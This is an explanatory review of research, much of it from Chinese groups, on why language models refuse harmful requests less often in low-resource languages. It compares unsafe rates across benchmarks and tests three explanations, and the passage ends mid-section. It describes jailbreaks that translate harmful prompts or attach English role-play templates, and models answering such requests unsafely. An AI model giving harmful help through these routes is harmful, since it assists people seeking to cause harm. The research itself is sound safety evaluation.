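# Why language models refuse less outside English: explanations from Chinese jailbreak research and how they fared

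## What does it mean for a model's refusals to depend on language?

Refusal is language-dependent when a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, refuses a harmful request in one language but answers it in another. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT for help concealing self-harm in four languages. ChatGPT refused in English and Chinese but gave unsafe answers in Thai and Swahili. The request meant the same thing in all four languages, so something besides its meaning affected whether the model refused.

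Some models released after 2023 still behave this way. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) found in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* that three models released in 2024 refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plentiful web text and 43.9% in languages with very little. The models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so the result may not hold for the largest current systems.

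Researchers agree that language models refuse less outside English, but not on why. Groups in mainland China, often with partners in Hong Kong and Singapore, have offered three explanations: that safety training uses mostly English data, that a model's understanding carries over to other languages more than its refusals do, and that models process other languages through English-like internal representations.

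### How a model learns to refuse

Developers train a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, an organisation that archives the public web. Google's C4 and Hugging Face's FineWeb, two well-known training sets, are filtered versions of its archive. Common Crawl says the archive contains too much English, and in December 2024 it launched a project that invites speakers of other languages to help correct this. There is still enough text in other languages for a model to learn many of them.

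Safety training comes later and uses far less text. Developers show the model good replies to harmful requests, or ask people to compare candidate replies and then adjust the model towards the ones people preferred (reinforcement learning from human feedback). These examples and judgements are the safety data. A model that has learned from them should decline harmful requests, which is what refusal means here, and still answer harmless ones.

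*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak as submitting a modified prompt to get an on-topic answer to a request that the model has learned to refuse. Translating the request fits this definition, but many people write to chatbots in Bengali because they speak it. Deng and colleagues therefore separate an unintentional scenario, in which the user asks in another language, from an intentional one, in which an attacker also attaches an English instruction meant to defeat the model's safeguards. The unintentional scenario is more useful for studying causes. With the attacker's instruction attached, unsafe answers became much more common across languages and varied less with the language's resource level, probably because the instruction outweighed the effect of language.

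### Resource levels and failure rates

A language's resource level is the amount of text in it that is available for training. Deng and colleagues measure it by the language's share of Common Crawl: above 1% is high, 0.1% to 1% is medium, and below 0.1% is low. On this scale, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese are high-resource; Arabic, Korean and Thai are medium; and Bengali, Swahili and Javanese are low. The number of speakers doesn't affect the classification, so Bengali is low-resource despite having 285 million native speakers by the paper's figure.

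The scale is a proxy. Aziz and colleagues use it because developers usually do not disclose the mix of languages in their pretraining data. The mixes that are known can differ considerably from the scale. Chinese made up 0.13% of the pretraining text of Meta's LLaMA-2, according to figures collected in *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023). Papers also disagree on how to class Chinese. Deng and colleagues treat it as high-resource. *A Cross-Language Investigation into Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) calls it low-resource while citing the same Common Crawl scheme, and *Who Transfers Safety?* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) places it among "non-high-resource" languages.

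Resource level measures how much pretraining text a language has, not how much safety data. But a language with little web text probably has little safety data too, and the model probably both understands it less well and represents it less like English. Under all three explanations, harmful answers should become more common as resource level falls, so finding that pattern does not help to choose between them.

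Studies mainly report failures as an unsafe rate, the share of all responses that contain or assist with harmful content, or as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils. Another language model usually labels the responses, often after machine translation into English.

Neither measure counts refusals directly, and a response can be harmless because it is unusable rather than because the model refused. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports that, in four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, harmful responses fell from 64.3% in English to an average of 52.7% in four lower-resource languages. Refusals stayed near 25%, but the share of failed replies, such as unusable text, rose from an estimated 8.2% to 22.0%. Deng and colleagues count irrelevant or incoherent answers separately as "invalid". Of the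 three open models they tried, Llama2-chat had the lowest unsafe rate but also produced significantly more invalid responses. A low ASR in Swahili is therefore weak evidence that a model refuses in Swahili unless someone has checked what it wrote.

### Layers and hidden states

Some of the explanations concern what happens inside the model. A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, and each layer revises the numbers based on the surrounding text. The list at a given layer is called the hidden state. The model computes its next token from the hidden state at the last layer.

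Researchers can treat the list of numbers that a layer produces for each input as a point in a space with many dimensions, and see which inputs lie close together. In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the same queries in several languages to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. In the early layers, the points clustered by language. In the middle layers, they clustered by meaning, so a question in English lay near its Swahili translation. In the late layers, which prepare the output in a particular language, they clustered by language again. *LASA* calls the layer where grouping by meaning most outweighs grouping by language the semantic bottleneck.

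Researchers can also look for a direction in this space. Aziz and colleagues subtract the average hidden state of many harmless requests from that of many harmful ones. The difference, scaled to length one, is the harmfulness direction *v*. For a new request *x* with hidden state *h(x)*, the product *s(x) = h(x) · v* measures how far the request lies towards the harmful side. There is also a refusal direction, whose strength governs whether the model refuses. To test a direction's effect, researchers can add it to the hidden states or remove it, and see whether the model's replies change.

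### Who the research groups are

The label "mainland China" fits some of this work better than the rest. Deng and colleagues come from DAMO Academy, the research arm of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, but their paper gives a Singapore address for it. They also list Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, the Chinese University of Hong Kong, and Hupan Lab in Hangzhou. Hupan Lab is the only mainland address, and only two of the four authors list it. Wang and colleagues were affiliated with Tencent AI Lab, the Chinese University of Hong Kong, and that university's Shenzhen campus; three of them were interns at Tencent at the time. The paper by Li and colleagues has four authors from the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) and four from Nanyang.

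The two more recent papers have closer ties to mainland China. Yang and colleagues are at Tsinghua University and Alibaba, and list no partner outside the mainland. Zhang and colleagues' paper has nine authors. Six are at mainland universities, with three at Nanjing University of Science and Technology, two at Nanjing University and one at Harbin Institute of Technology. The other three, including the corresponding author, are at the National University of Singapore.

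Chinese jailbreak research from 2023 and 2024 mostly tested American systems: ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google's PaLM-2, LLaMA-2 and Vicuna, a chatbot built on Meta's LLaMA models. The two papers from 2026 include Alibaba's Qwen models alongside Llama. The early studies could show that refusal weakened outside English, but they provided little evidence about models whose developers work mainly in Chinese.

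### The three explanations

The imbalanced-data account holds that models learn to refuse mainly in English because most of the safety examples they learn from are in English. Li and colleagues write that both pretraining and safety training have concentrated on English, and Wang and colleagues at Tencent state that most safety data is English. Neither paper gives a count of safety examples by language. The DAMO and USTC groups both tried the natural remedy, training models further on safety examples in several languages. But the Tencent group also notes that models often respond safely outside English even though most of their safety data is English, so some of the training must carry over, and the quantity of data in a language cannot be all that matters.

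Wei and colleagues introduced the term "mismatched generalization" in 2023 for cases where a model's abilities carry over to a domain but its safety training does not. Deng and colleagues apply the idea to languages, arguing that the model acquires its multilingual ability in pretraining and that the later safety stage does not regulate that ability properly. Yang and colleagues argue that understanding is largely independent of language, while safety alignment depends on the languages of its training data because it works on the surface text and not on the meaning that the middle layers extract. On this view, the problem is how the model learns from the data rather than how much data there is. If refusal depended on meaning, English examples would be enough, and a shortage of Swahili ones would do little damage.

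The English-centric account holds that a model processes other languages through representations centred on English. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, consider whether a model works in a space centred on English or whatever language dominates its pretraining, in a space that belongs to no language, or in a different space for each input language. Their evidence favours a space centred on English. Zhang and colleagues extend the hypothesis to refusal. They look for shared safety neurons, which matter for refusal both in English and in another given language, and argue that refusal in less-resourced languages depends heavily on them. On this view, a model refuses a Swahili request to the extent that it maps the request onto the representations that the English equivalent would produce. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal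 Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, also consider a rival hypothesis, that refusal directions from any language the model handles well may be roughly interchangeable. In that case, English has no special role.

| Account | Proposed cause | What one should observe | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imbalanced data | Little safety data in the language | Safety data in a language raises refusal there; a model safety-trained mainly in Chinese refuses best in Chinese | Safety data in a language does no more for it than the same amount in other languages |
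| Mismatched generalization | Understanding transfers to the language and refusal does not | Failures are worst where the model understands enough to answer but refusal has not transferred | Refusal keeps pace with understanding from language to language |
| English-centric processing | The input maps poorly onto English-like representations | Refusal tracks closeness to English representations; English works better than other languages as an anchor | Another language works just as well as an anchor |

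These predictions are harder to test than they look in the table. The prediction about Chinese applies only to models whose safety training was mainly in Chinese, and a model built in China may not have been trained that way.

If mismatched generalization explains the gap, harmful help should peak in languages the model understands well enough to help in, but to which its refusals have not fully transferred. A model that cannot follow a request cannot give much harmful help with it, and a model whose refusals have fully transferred will decline. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, the four smaller models recovered the goal of 99.2% of English requests but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in the lower-resource languages. A test therefore has to measure comprehension alongside harm.

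An anchor is the language whose safe behaviour a training method tries to copy into the others. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses English as the anchor in its main experiments and also tries Chinese with Qwen-3-8B. This is the right kind of comparison because the model stays the same while the anchor changes. A good result for Chinese would still be debatable, because Schut and colleagues' hypothesis allows for a representation space centred on the main pretraining language, and a model pretrained on a lot of Chinese might have a second centre.

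All three accounts can also be true at once. Suppose a model has almost no Swahili safety data. Its refusals in Swahili must then come from training in other languages, mostly English. That transfer may be incomplete, perhaps because Swahili requests map poorly onto English-like representations. In this example, the first account describes the training data, the second describes the result of training, and the third describes the mechanism inside the model. This overlap limits what researchers can learn from the most popular experiment, which is to add safety data in the language where refusals are weak. If Swahili refusals rise after researchers add Swahili data, the result supports the imbalanced-data account, but the new examples may have worked by bringing the model's representations of Swahili requests closer to those of their English counterparts.

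Mismatched generalization may describe the gap more than explain it. Saying that a model's abilities generalize to Swahili but its refusals do not nearly restates the observation that it gives competent answers to harmful requests in Swahili. Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalization a "failure mode" and trace it to pretraining data that is larger and more varied than safety data, which is again an imbalance in data. It becomes a separate explanation only when someone specifies what fails to transfer. Aziz and colleagues distinguish two possibilities. The model may not recognise the Swahili request as harmful, or it may recognise the harm and still not refuse. The reply can look the same in both cases, so researchers have to examine the hidden states to tell them apart.

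## How large a gap did Chinese research groups measure?

In 2023 and early 2024, the DAMO, Tencent and USTC groups each translated harmful questions into several languages and tested ChatGPT on them. All three found it safest in English. Their figures for other languages differ considerably because the groups asked different questions and counted failures differently.

### Plain requests

In a pilot, Deng and colleagues at DAMO took 15 harmful prompts from OpenAI's GPT-4 report and used Google Translate to put them into 30 languages, ten at each resource level. They then gave the prompts to ChatGPT (the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5-turbo). On average, about 11% of its answers were unsafe in high-resource languages, compared with 55% in low-resource ones. The prompts were deliberately tricky, so ordinary requests probably get harmful answers less often than this.

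The main dataset, MultiJail, adds 300 prompts from a collection that Anthropic built by asking people to provoke harmful replies from language models. Native speakers translated all 315 prompts into nine languages, three at each resource level, and other native speakers checked a sample. Deng and colleagues gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 the prompts first as plain requests and then with a jailbreak template attached. The table shows the unsafe rates in percent. The high-resource averages exclude English.

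| Model and condition | English | High | Medium | Low | Low ÷ high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, plain | 0.63 | 4.34 | 11.32 | 14.92 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4, plain | 0.95 | 3.60 | 4.13 | 10.16 | 2.8 |
| ChatGPT, template | 72.06 | 81.90 | 81.48 | 79.37 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4, template | 28.25 | 40.21 | 37.14 | 44.76 | 1.1 |

For plain requests, the unsafe rate in low-resource languages was roughly three times the rate in high-resource ones. It was about 24 times the English rate for ChatGPT and 11 times for GPT-4. These larger ratios are fragile because ChatGPT gave only two unsafe replies to the 315 English prompts (0.63%) and GPT-4 gave three (0.95%). One more unsafe English reply would have cut ChatGPT's ratio from 24 to 16. The differences in percentage points, 14 for ChatGPT and 9 for GPT-4, are a steadier measure of the gap.

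Three languages per level is also a small sample, and Bengali accounts for much of ChatGPT's result. ChatGPT's unsafe rate was 28.25% in Bengali but 8.57% in Javanese and 7.94% in Swahili, the same rate as in Vietnamese, a high-resource language. Without Bengali, the low-resource average would be 8.3%, below the medium-resource average. GPT-4's results fit the resource scale better because all three low-resource languages had higher unsafe rates than any other language.

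ChatGPT also failed on different prompts in different languages. It gave an unsafe reply to 28.25% of the prompts in Bengali, the worst of the three low-resource languages, but 35.24% drew an unsafe reply in at least one of the three. Some prompts that were answered safely in Bengali must therefore have failed in Swahili or Javanese, a difference that resource level alone can't explain.

The Tencent group's benchmark, XSafety, is much larger. Wang and colleagues collected 200 items for each of 14 kinds of safety problem, or 2,800 items in each of ten widely spoken languages. Most of the items come from a Chinese safety benchmark, with those specific to China removed. ChatGPT's unsafe rate was 1.0% in English and averaged 15.9% in the other nine languages. The figures were 10.3% and 18.7% for PaLM-2, and 14.6% and 23.6% for LLaMA-2. ChatGPT's average outside English was about 16 times its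 English rate, in large part because the English rate was so low. The other two models had ratios below 2 and gaps of 8 and 9 percentage points, compared with 15 for ChatGPT.

XSafety's ranking of languages matches resource level only loosely. Bengali was again the worst for ChatGPT, at 37.4%. But Japanese (21.0%), German (14.7%) and French (13.7%), all high-resource on the Common Crawl scale, did worse than medium-resource Arabic (9.2%). *LLMs Lost in Translation*, a later benchmark of ten models, also found inconsistent safety across five high-resource European languages.

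Some of XSafety's gap isn't about refusal. One of its 14 categories consists of multiple-choice questions about physical safety, such as which of two ways to keep warm is dangerous, and a wrong choice counts as unsafe. A model that misreads a question in Hindi can therefore give an "unsafe" answer without helping anyone do harm. This category was the hardest for ChatGPT across languages.

Li and colleagues at USTC and Nanyang collected 745 harmful English questions and translated them into eight other languages with Microsoft's translation service. They then translated each version back into English and kept the 365 questions that stayed close to the original in every language. Three of the researchers labelled the replies by hand. GPT-4's attack success rate was high only in Swahili and roughly even across the other languages. Vicuna-7B-v1.5, the one model with detailed figures by language,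 fulfilled 51.2% of the requests in English, 54.5% in Chinese, 77.5% in Arabic and 92.1% in Swahili.

The USTC rates are high partly because a model might reasonably answer many of the questions. The group took its categories from rules on permitted use, which cover political campaigning as well as fraud. GPT-4 answered 2.7% of the fraud questions and 99.2% of the campaigning questions, one of which asks how to use big data in campaign strategy. Questions that a model answers in every language raise the overall rate but can't show a difference between languages.

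### What a jailbreak template does to the gap

Adding an English role-play template to the prompts raised ChatGPT's average unsafe rate outside English from 10.19% to 80.92%, and the rate was no longer higher in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. GPT-4's average rose from 5.96% to 40.71%, with the lowest rate in medium-resource languages. Li and colleagues tested seven templates and also found only slight differences between resource levels.

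Resource level more likely affects how often a model refuses than how harmful it is in general. If a shortage of text made a model more harmful in general, the resource trend should have persisted with the template. A template that defeats refusal in every language would remove most of a trend caused by differences in refusal. Both models were still safer in English than in the other languages on average, but the differences between languages no longer followed the amount of text available.

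ChatGPT gave unsafe replies to 7.94% of the plain Swahili prompts and to 83.49% of the same prompts with the English template. It could evidently answer most of them, so its low rate on the plain prompts probably reflects safe behaviour more than incomprehension. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the template may have helped ChatGPT work out what to do.

When Deng and colleagues translated the template as well, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate fell to 58.66%, with the largest drop in low-resource languages. They suggest the model didn't fully understand the translated instructions. A shortage of training text can therefore make a model either less or more harmful, depending on whether it weakens the model's understanding or its tendency to refuse. Anyone who explains the gap by a shortage of text has to show which of the two it weakens, and by how much.

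### Translation, judging and unusable answers

Poor translation could also produce a gap, by garbling a request until the model no longer detects that it is harmful. This seems to have mattered little in MultiJail. When Deng and colleagues replaced the human translations with machine ones, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate outside English rose from 10.19% to 11.15%, a small change compared with the differences between languages.

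Machine translation may distort other datasets more. In *LinguaSafe*, Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025) checked samples of safety prompts translated by a language model and found errors in 71% of those in Bengali and 36% of those in Malay. After automatic revision and human review, the error rates fell to 12% and 3%. The USTC group's filter guards against such errors, but it also discarded half of the questions. The remaining questions are easy for software to translate and may also be easier for models to understand.

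Labelling errors are a larger concern for XSafety, where ChatGPT labelled the replies after they were machine-translated into English. Wang and colleagues had people check 4,000 replies from ChatGPT and LLaMA-2 in eight languages. For ChatGPT's replies, the automatic labels were correct 94.8% of the time in English, but only 85.8% in Russian and 86.2% in Hindi. They overstated the unsafe rate in both Russian and Hindi. In Russian, the rate was 12.6% by the automatic labels and 8.7% by the human labels.

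Averaged over the seven non-English languages in this check, ChatGPT's unsafe rate was 10.4% by the judge's labels and 8.5% by human labels. In English the figures were 2.0% and 2.3%. Human labelling narrows the gap by about a quarter, from 8.4 points to 6.2. LLaMA-2's gap was 15.2 points with either set of labels, so the bias doesn't affect every model. The check didn't cover Arabic or Bengali, the language in which ChatGPT's reported unsafe rate was highest.

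Invalid replies can hide a gap because they lower the unsafe rate without any refusal. The ratio *u* / (*u* + *s*), where *u* and *s* are the shares of unsafe and safe replies, excludes them. In MultiJail, Vicuna's unsafe rate was 57.14% in English and 23.49% in Bengali, but 74.60% of its Bengali replies were invalid and 1.90% were safe. Among valid replies, 60% were unsafe in English and 93% in Bengali.

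The correction is small for ChatGPT and GPT-4 because they gave far fewer invalid replies. It raises the ratio of the unsafe rate in low-resource languages to the rate in high-resource languages from 3.4 to 3.7 for ChatGPT and from 2.8 to 3.0 for GPT-4.

Differences in labelling may also explain a conflict between two of the studies. Deng and colleagues at DAMO found Vicuna-7B-v1.5 unsafe less often in Swahili (40.95%) than in English, while Li and colleagues at USTC found a long-context version of the same model unsafe far more often in Swahili (92.1%) than in English. Deng's group labelled another 53.33% of the Swahili replies invalid, and the unsafe and invalid replies together make 94.28%, close to Li's figure. Li's group had a separate category for irrelevant replies but may have defined it differently. The two studies also used different questions, so the match could be a coincidence.

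Averages by resource level are also hard to compare, because the USTC group counts Chinese as low-resource and the DAMO group does not. In the USTC results, Vicuna's rate in Chinese is close to its rates in Russian and Portuguese and far below its rate in Swahili. Averaging Chinese with Swahili gives a "low-resource" rate of 73.3%, against 92.1% for Swahili alone. Labeling Chinese low-resource may be a mistake, because the sentence that does so also implies that Swahili is high-resource, while the results section calls Swahili low-resource. Figures for single languages are safer to compare than group averages.

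### The gap in 2025 and 2026

Developers have long since replaced the models in these early studies. Later tests suggest that the gap has nearly disappeared in the leading closed models but remains large in several open models, especially small ones.

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a study by the American company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, reran MultiJail on 13 newer models. The overall unsafe rate was 24.5% in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones, which here include English. Three models account for the whole difference: Llama-3.1-8B, with a gap of 17.4 points, the Korean model EXAONE-3.5-7.8B, with 9.4, and Mistral Large 3, with 8.8. The other ten were on average very slightly safer in low-resource languages. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had gaps of at most half a point, while Gemini 3 Pro was 2.8 points less safe in low-resource languages.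 These results may not hold for models released since.

The overall comparison is weaker than it looks. Running MultiJail's 3,150 prompts once through 13 models produces 40,950 replies, but Lee and colleagues report exactly twice that number. They may have pooled plain requests with templated ones, which would also explain why the unsafe rates are above 20%. If so, the template probably reduced the difference between languages, as it did for ChatGPT in 2023. They report that the 2.3-point difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.24), but with tens of thousands of replies in each group, a simple test would find a difference of that size highly significant. The p-value is therefore little reason to dismiss the difference.

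Another experiment in the same paper avoids the problem of templates. Lee and colleagues wrote short, direct versions of 1,235 harmful requests about security and crime, and gave them to 14 models in English and Korean. Five closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google complied less often in Korean than in English, by 4.5 points on average. Five open models, among them DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3, complied more often in Korean, by 6.0 points. The closed models' lower compliance may partly reflect general caution in Korean, because refusals of harmless requests also rose in Korean in the paper's main experiment, roughly doubling in some cases. Korean is a medium-resource language, so the result may not extend to lower-resource languages such as Swahili or Bengali.

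*Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested seven commercial models from 2024 and 2025 on MultiJail prompts in Afrikaans, Swahili, Zulu and Xhosa. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful replies more than 10% of the time, reaching 17.4% in Zulu. Every model did best in English, but the effect of language on harmful replies was not statistically significant. With only 47 prompts, the test could not rule out a gap of several percentage points. Language did affect how often the models gave nonsensical or irrelevant replies.

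Marx and Dunaiski's low rates should be compared with ChatGPT's 2023 rate in Swahili without the jailbreak template, which was 7.94%, and they show little sign of progress in that language. Marx and Dunaiski present them as a great improvement because they compare them with 83.49%, ChatGPT's rate with the template.

Small open models still show a wide gap. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) translated 385 harmful prompts into 17 languages and gave them to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse about 8% of the prompts in English, Spanish, Chinese, German and French, and more than 70% in the lower-resource languages, including 97% in Zulu and 100% in Yoruba. The study counts any reply that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, unless it is very short or in the wrong language. Fluent answers that miss the point therefore count, so the figures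 are probably higher than MultiJail's method would give. *LSR* (2026) measures refusals directly and reports that they fall from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in four West African languages.

Aziz and colleagues also tested harmless requests, because a low refusal rate could simply mean that a model follows its training badly in a language it hardly knows. In low-resource languages, the small models in their study kept answering harmless requests but refused fewer harmful ones, which suggests that refusal weakens more than the general ability to respond.

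*LinguaSafe*, the most recent of the large mainland Chinese benchmarks covered here, shows no clear ordering of languages by resource level. Ning and colleagues, who work at Shanghai AI Laboratory and three mainland universities, scored nine models in 12 languages, where a higher score means a less safe model. GPT-4o scored 15.6 in English, 24.5 in Bengali, 27.6 in Chinese and 30.5 in Hungarian, a medium-resource language. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was safer by this measure in Thai (5.9) and Arabic (7.0) than in English (14.0), though it also rejected a lot of harmless material in Thai and Arabic. The scores are weak evidence about refusal because half of each score comes from a multiple-choice test of whether the model recognises harmful content.

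Recent reviews tend to describe the gap as persistent, partly because they rely on older results. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reaches that conclusion from 50 studies, but its most striking figure, a 79% success rate for attacks on GPT-4 in low-resource languages, dates from 2023. Yong and Kreutzer (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications and found a growing "language gap", by which they mean that safety researchers concentrate on English, not that models are getting worse in other languages.

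## Is the gap caused by a shortage of safety training data outside English?

Experiments so far only partly support the imbalanced-data account, the idea that models refuse less in a language because they were trained on too little safety data in it. Adding safety data in a language often makes a model refuse more in that language, but models trained on equal amounts in every language still refuse less in low-resource languages.

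### Pretraining text as a stand-in for safety data

The DAMO, Tencent and USTC groups all assume that developers do safety training mainly in English. Wang and colleagues at Tencent offer some evidence by comparing ChatGPT with PaLM-2. ChatGPT was 9.3 points safer in English but only 2.8 points safer on average in the other nine languages. They suggest that OpenAI put more work into safety, mostly in English, and that only part of the benefit carried over to other languages. This is a reasonable reading, though the two models differ in many other ways.

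None of the three groups could see the safety data behind the commercial models they tested. Instead, they used each language's share of pretraining text, either in Common Crawl or in a particular model's known training mix. Open models don't solve the problem. Meta released the chat version of LLaMA-2 without disclosing which languages its safety data was in, as Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Language Barrier*.

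Languages with little web text usually have little safety data too, so using the amount of web text as a stand-in for the amount of safety data can't show why a model answers harmful requests in Hausa. The model may have seen too few refusals in Hausa, or it may know Hausa too poorly to apply what it learned from refusals in English.

Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited 21 public resources that cover Hausa, Swahili or French. They found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in either Hausa or Swahili. Swahili fell between Hausa and French on most of their measures, although the Common Crawl scale puts it in the same low tier as Hausa, so the supply of safety data only loosely follows the supply of web text. Several of the resources are tests rather than training sets, and the audit can't show what OpenAI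 or Meta collected privately.

XSafety, the Tencent benchmark, provides a counterexample to the idea that models are less safe in languages with less pretraining text. ChatGPT was safer in Chinese than in French, even though the pretraining text for GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model whose language mix is public, had 18 times as much French as Chinese. The table compares the two languages across three models, in percent.

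| Model | Chinese share of text | Chinese unsafe rate | French share of text | French unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3's shares) | 0.10 | 8.1 | 1.82 | 13.7 |
| PaLM-2 (estimated shares) | 3.45 | 21.6 | 1.97 | 15.4 |
| LLaMA-2 | 0.13 | 26.5 | 0.16 | 16.8 |

A language's share of the pretraining data predicts safety poorly in all three models. PaLM-2 was probably trained on more Chinese than French but was less safe in Chinese. LLaMA-2 was trained on nearly equal amounts of the two, yet had a safety gap of almost ten points between them. Share does seem to matter when it is very small, since Hindi and Bengali made up tiny shares of GPT-3's training text and had high unsafe rates in ChatGPT. But French and German, which had the largest shares after English, were less safe than Spanish, Russian, Chinese and Arabic.

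The ChatGPT comparison is fragile, however. Wang and colleagues offer GPT-3's shares only as a reference, because OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's. When people labelled a subset of the replies, the unsafe rates were 5.8% in Chinese and 6.6% in French, a difference of about two replies in 250. Most XSafety items were also originally Chinese, while all the French versions are translations.

Even if the difference is real, it is stronger evidence against the stand-in for safety data than against the account itself, because OpenAI may have had more safety data in Chinese than in French. As long as nobody outside the company can check, a defender of the account can explain almost any ranking of languages this way. Experiments in which researchers control the safety data are more informative.

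### Adding safety data in other languages

Deng and colleagues tested whether adding safety training data in other languages would help, using a method they call Self-Defence. They gave ChatGPT a few English examples and had it write more, for a total of 50 pairs of requests and replies. In 30% of the pairs, the reply explained why an unsafe request was inappropriate. The rest were ordinary questions with helpful answers. ChatGPT then translated the pairs into the nine other languages of MultiJail, and the researchers fine-tuned it on all 500 pairs. Its average unsafe rate outside English fell from 10.19% to 3.95% on plain requests, and from 80.92% to 60.00% with the jailbreak template.

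That is a large effect for 15 unsafe requests per language. ChatGPT probably already had most of what it needed from its English safety training, and the new pairs taught it to apply this in more languages. If a shortage of examples had left it without any basis for refusing in Bengali or Thai, so few new ones would hardly have been enough.

Deng and colleagues also varied the share of safety pairs and tested each version on a sample of MultiJail. The share of plain requests that got safe replies rose from 82.33% with no safety pairs to 93.00% when 30% of the pairs were about safety. With the template attached, the figures were 37.00% and 34.00%, so the safety pairs may have contributed little to the improvement there. Only larger shares helped, but they also lowered average accuracy on two general tests, which fell from 46.67% with no safety pairs to 35.28% when every pair was about safety.

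SeaLLM-v2, a model for Southeast Asian languages that several of the same researchers helped to build, gave unsafe answers far less often in the languages it was trained for than in Arabic or Swahili. MultiJail covers three of its target languages, and its unsafe rates were 4.44% in Thai, 2.86% in Vietnamese and 6.03% in Javanese. ChatGPT's were 18.10%, 7.94% and 8.57%, and GPT-4's were 5.08%, 4.76% and 11.43%. SeaLLM-v2's lead over GPT-4 in Thai amounts to only two prompts out of 315. Its unsafe rates were 18.73% in Arabic and 30.48% in Swahili. Javanese has far less web text than Arabic, so the developers' choice of training data evidently mattered more than the amount of text on the web.

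Deng and colleagues attribute SeaLLM-v2's refusals to language-specific safety tuning, but its developers also gave it extra pretraining in the same languages. Under 2% of its replies in Thai or Vietnamese were invalid (irrelevant or incoherent), compared with 64.13% in Swahili. Training in Thai gave the model both more safety data and a better command of the language, so the result doesn't show which made it refuse.

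The USTC group reported the largest improvement. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna-7B-v1.5 on 100 harmful questions in nine languages. The model had previously answered half of these questions in English. They kept its safe replies and wrote refusals for the rest. The attack success rate fell from 0.921 to 0.000 in Swahili, from 0.775 to 0.018 in Arabic, and from 0.512 to 0.007 in English.

Some of the improvement after fine-tuning may be memorisation, because the training questions came from the same 365-question benchmark that the group used for testing, and the paper describes no separate test set. The rates before fine-tuning match whole numbers of questions out of 365. Several of the later rates, such as 0.004, don't, but all of the later rates fit a set of 280 questions. If the researchers drew those 280 from the benchmark, they included at least 15 of the 100 training questions,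 because the benchmark has only 265 others, and they could have included all 100.

Another difficulty is that Vicuna wasn't safe in English to begin with. Deng and colleagues note that it had no specific safety tuning, and it fulfilled about half of the English requests in the USTC test. The fine-tuning taught it to refuse in nine languages at once, which is a different task from extending English refusals to Swahili. Since the benchmark includes many questions that a model might reasonably answer, a success rate near zero suggests that Vicuna learned to refuse whole kinds of questions, harmful or not. Li and colleagues found, however, that it still answered general questions accurately, though more briefly.

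### Why a working remedy leaves the cause open

Better versions of these experiments would still not show why refusals were weak, because Swahili examples could also help a model whose main problem was poor transfer from English. To distinguish that problem from a shortage of Swahili data, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on Swahili safety data and another on the same amount of English safety data, then compare how much Swahili refusals rise. Deng and colleagues and Li and colleagues trained on all their languages together, so their results don't show whether 500 English pairs would have worked as well.

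Safety training in English alone sometimes reduces harmful output in other languages. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) describes training mGPT, a small multilingual model, with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model using pairs of better and worse replies. All the pairs were in English, yet the probability of a toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9% across 17 languages. However, continuing a text without insults is easier than refusing a harmful request, and the tests covered only high- and medium-resource languages. Transfer seems less dependable for lower-resource languages. Yang and colleagues at Tsinghua found that safety training in three languages protected Thai but not Swahili.

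### Equal safety data, unequal results

Shen and colleagues, at Johns Hopkins and two other American universities, tested this explanation most directly. If a shortage of safety data causes the gap, a model trained on the same amount of it in every language should refuse about equally in all of them.

The researchers started with the 7-billion-parameter base version of LLaMA-2, which had no safety training. For safety data, they machine-translated HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human judgements about which of two replies is better, into several languages. They tested five high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu and Halh, a form of Mongolian). They trained one version of the model to imitate the better replies. They trained another further with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that scored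 replies in all the languages.

The table shows the percentage of each version's replies that were harmful. Shen and colleagues exclude irrelevant replies from this rate so that incoherent replies don't count as safe. The table also includes Meta's own chat version for comparison, though that version's mix of safety data is unknown.

| Version of LLaMA-2 | High-resource | Low-resource | Gap in points |
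|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.4 | 80.4 | 3.0 |
| Imitation of good replies | 57.4 | 70.6 | 13.2 |
| Reinforcement learning added | 66.0 | 78.0 | 12.0 |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6 | 57.0 | 21.4 |

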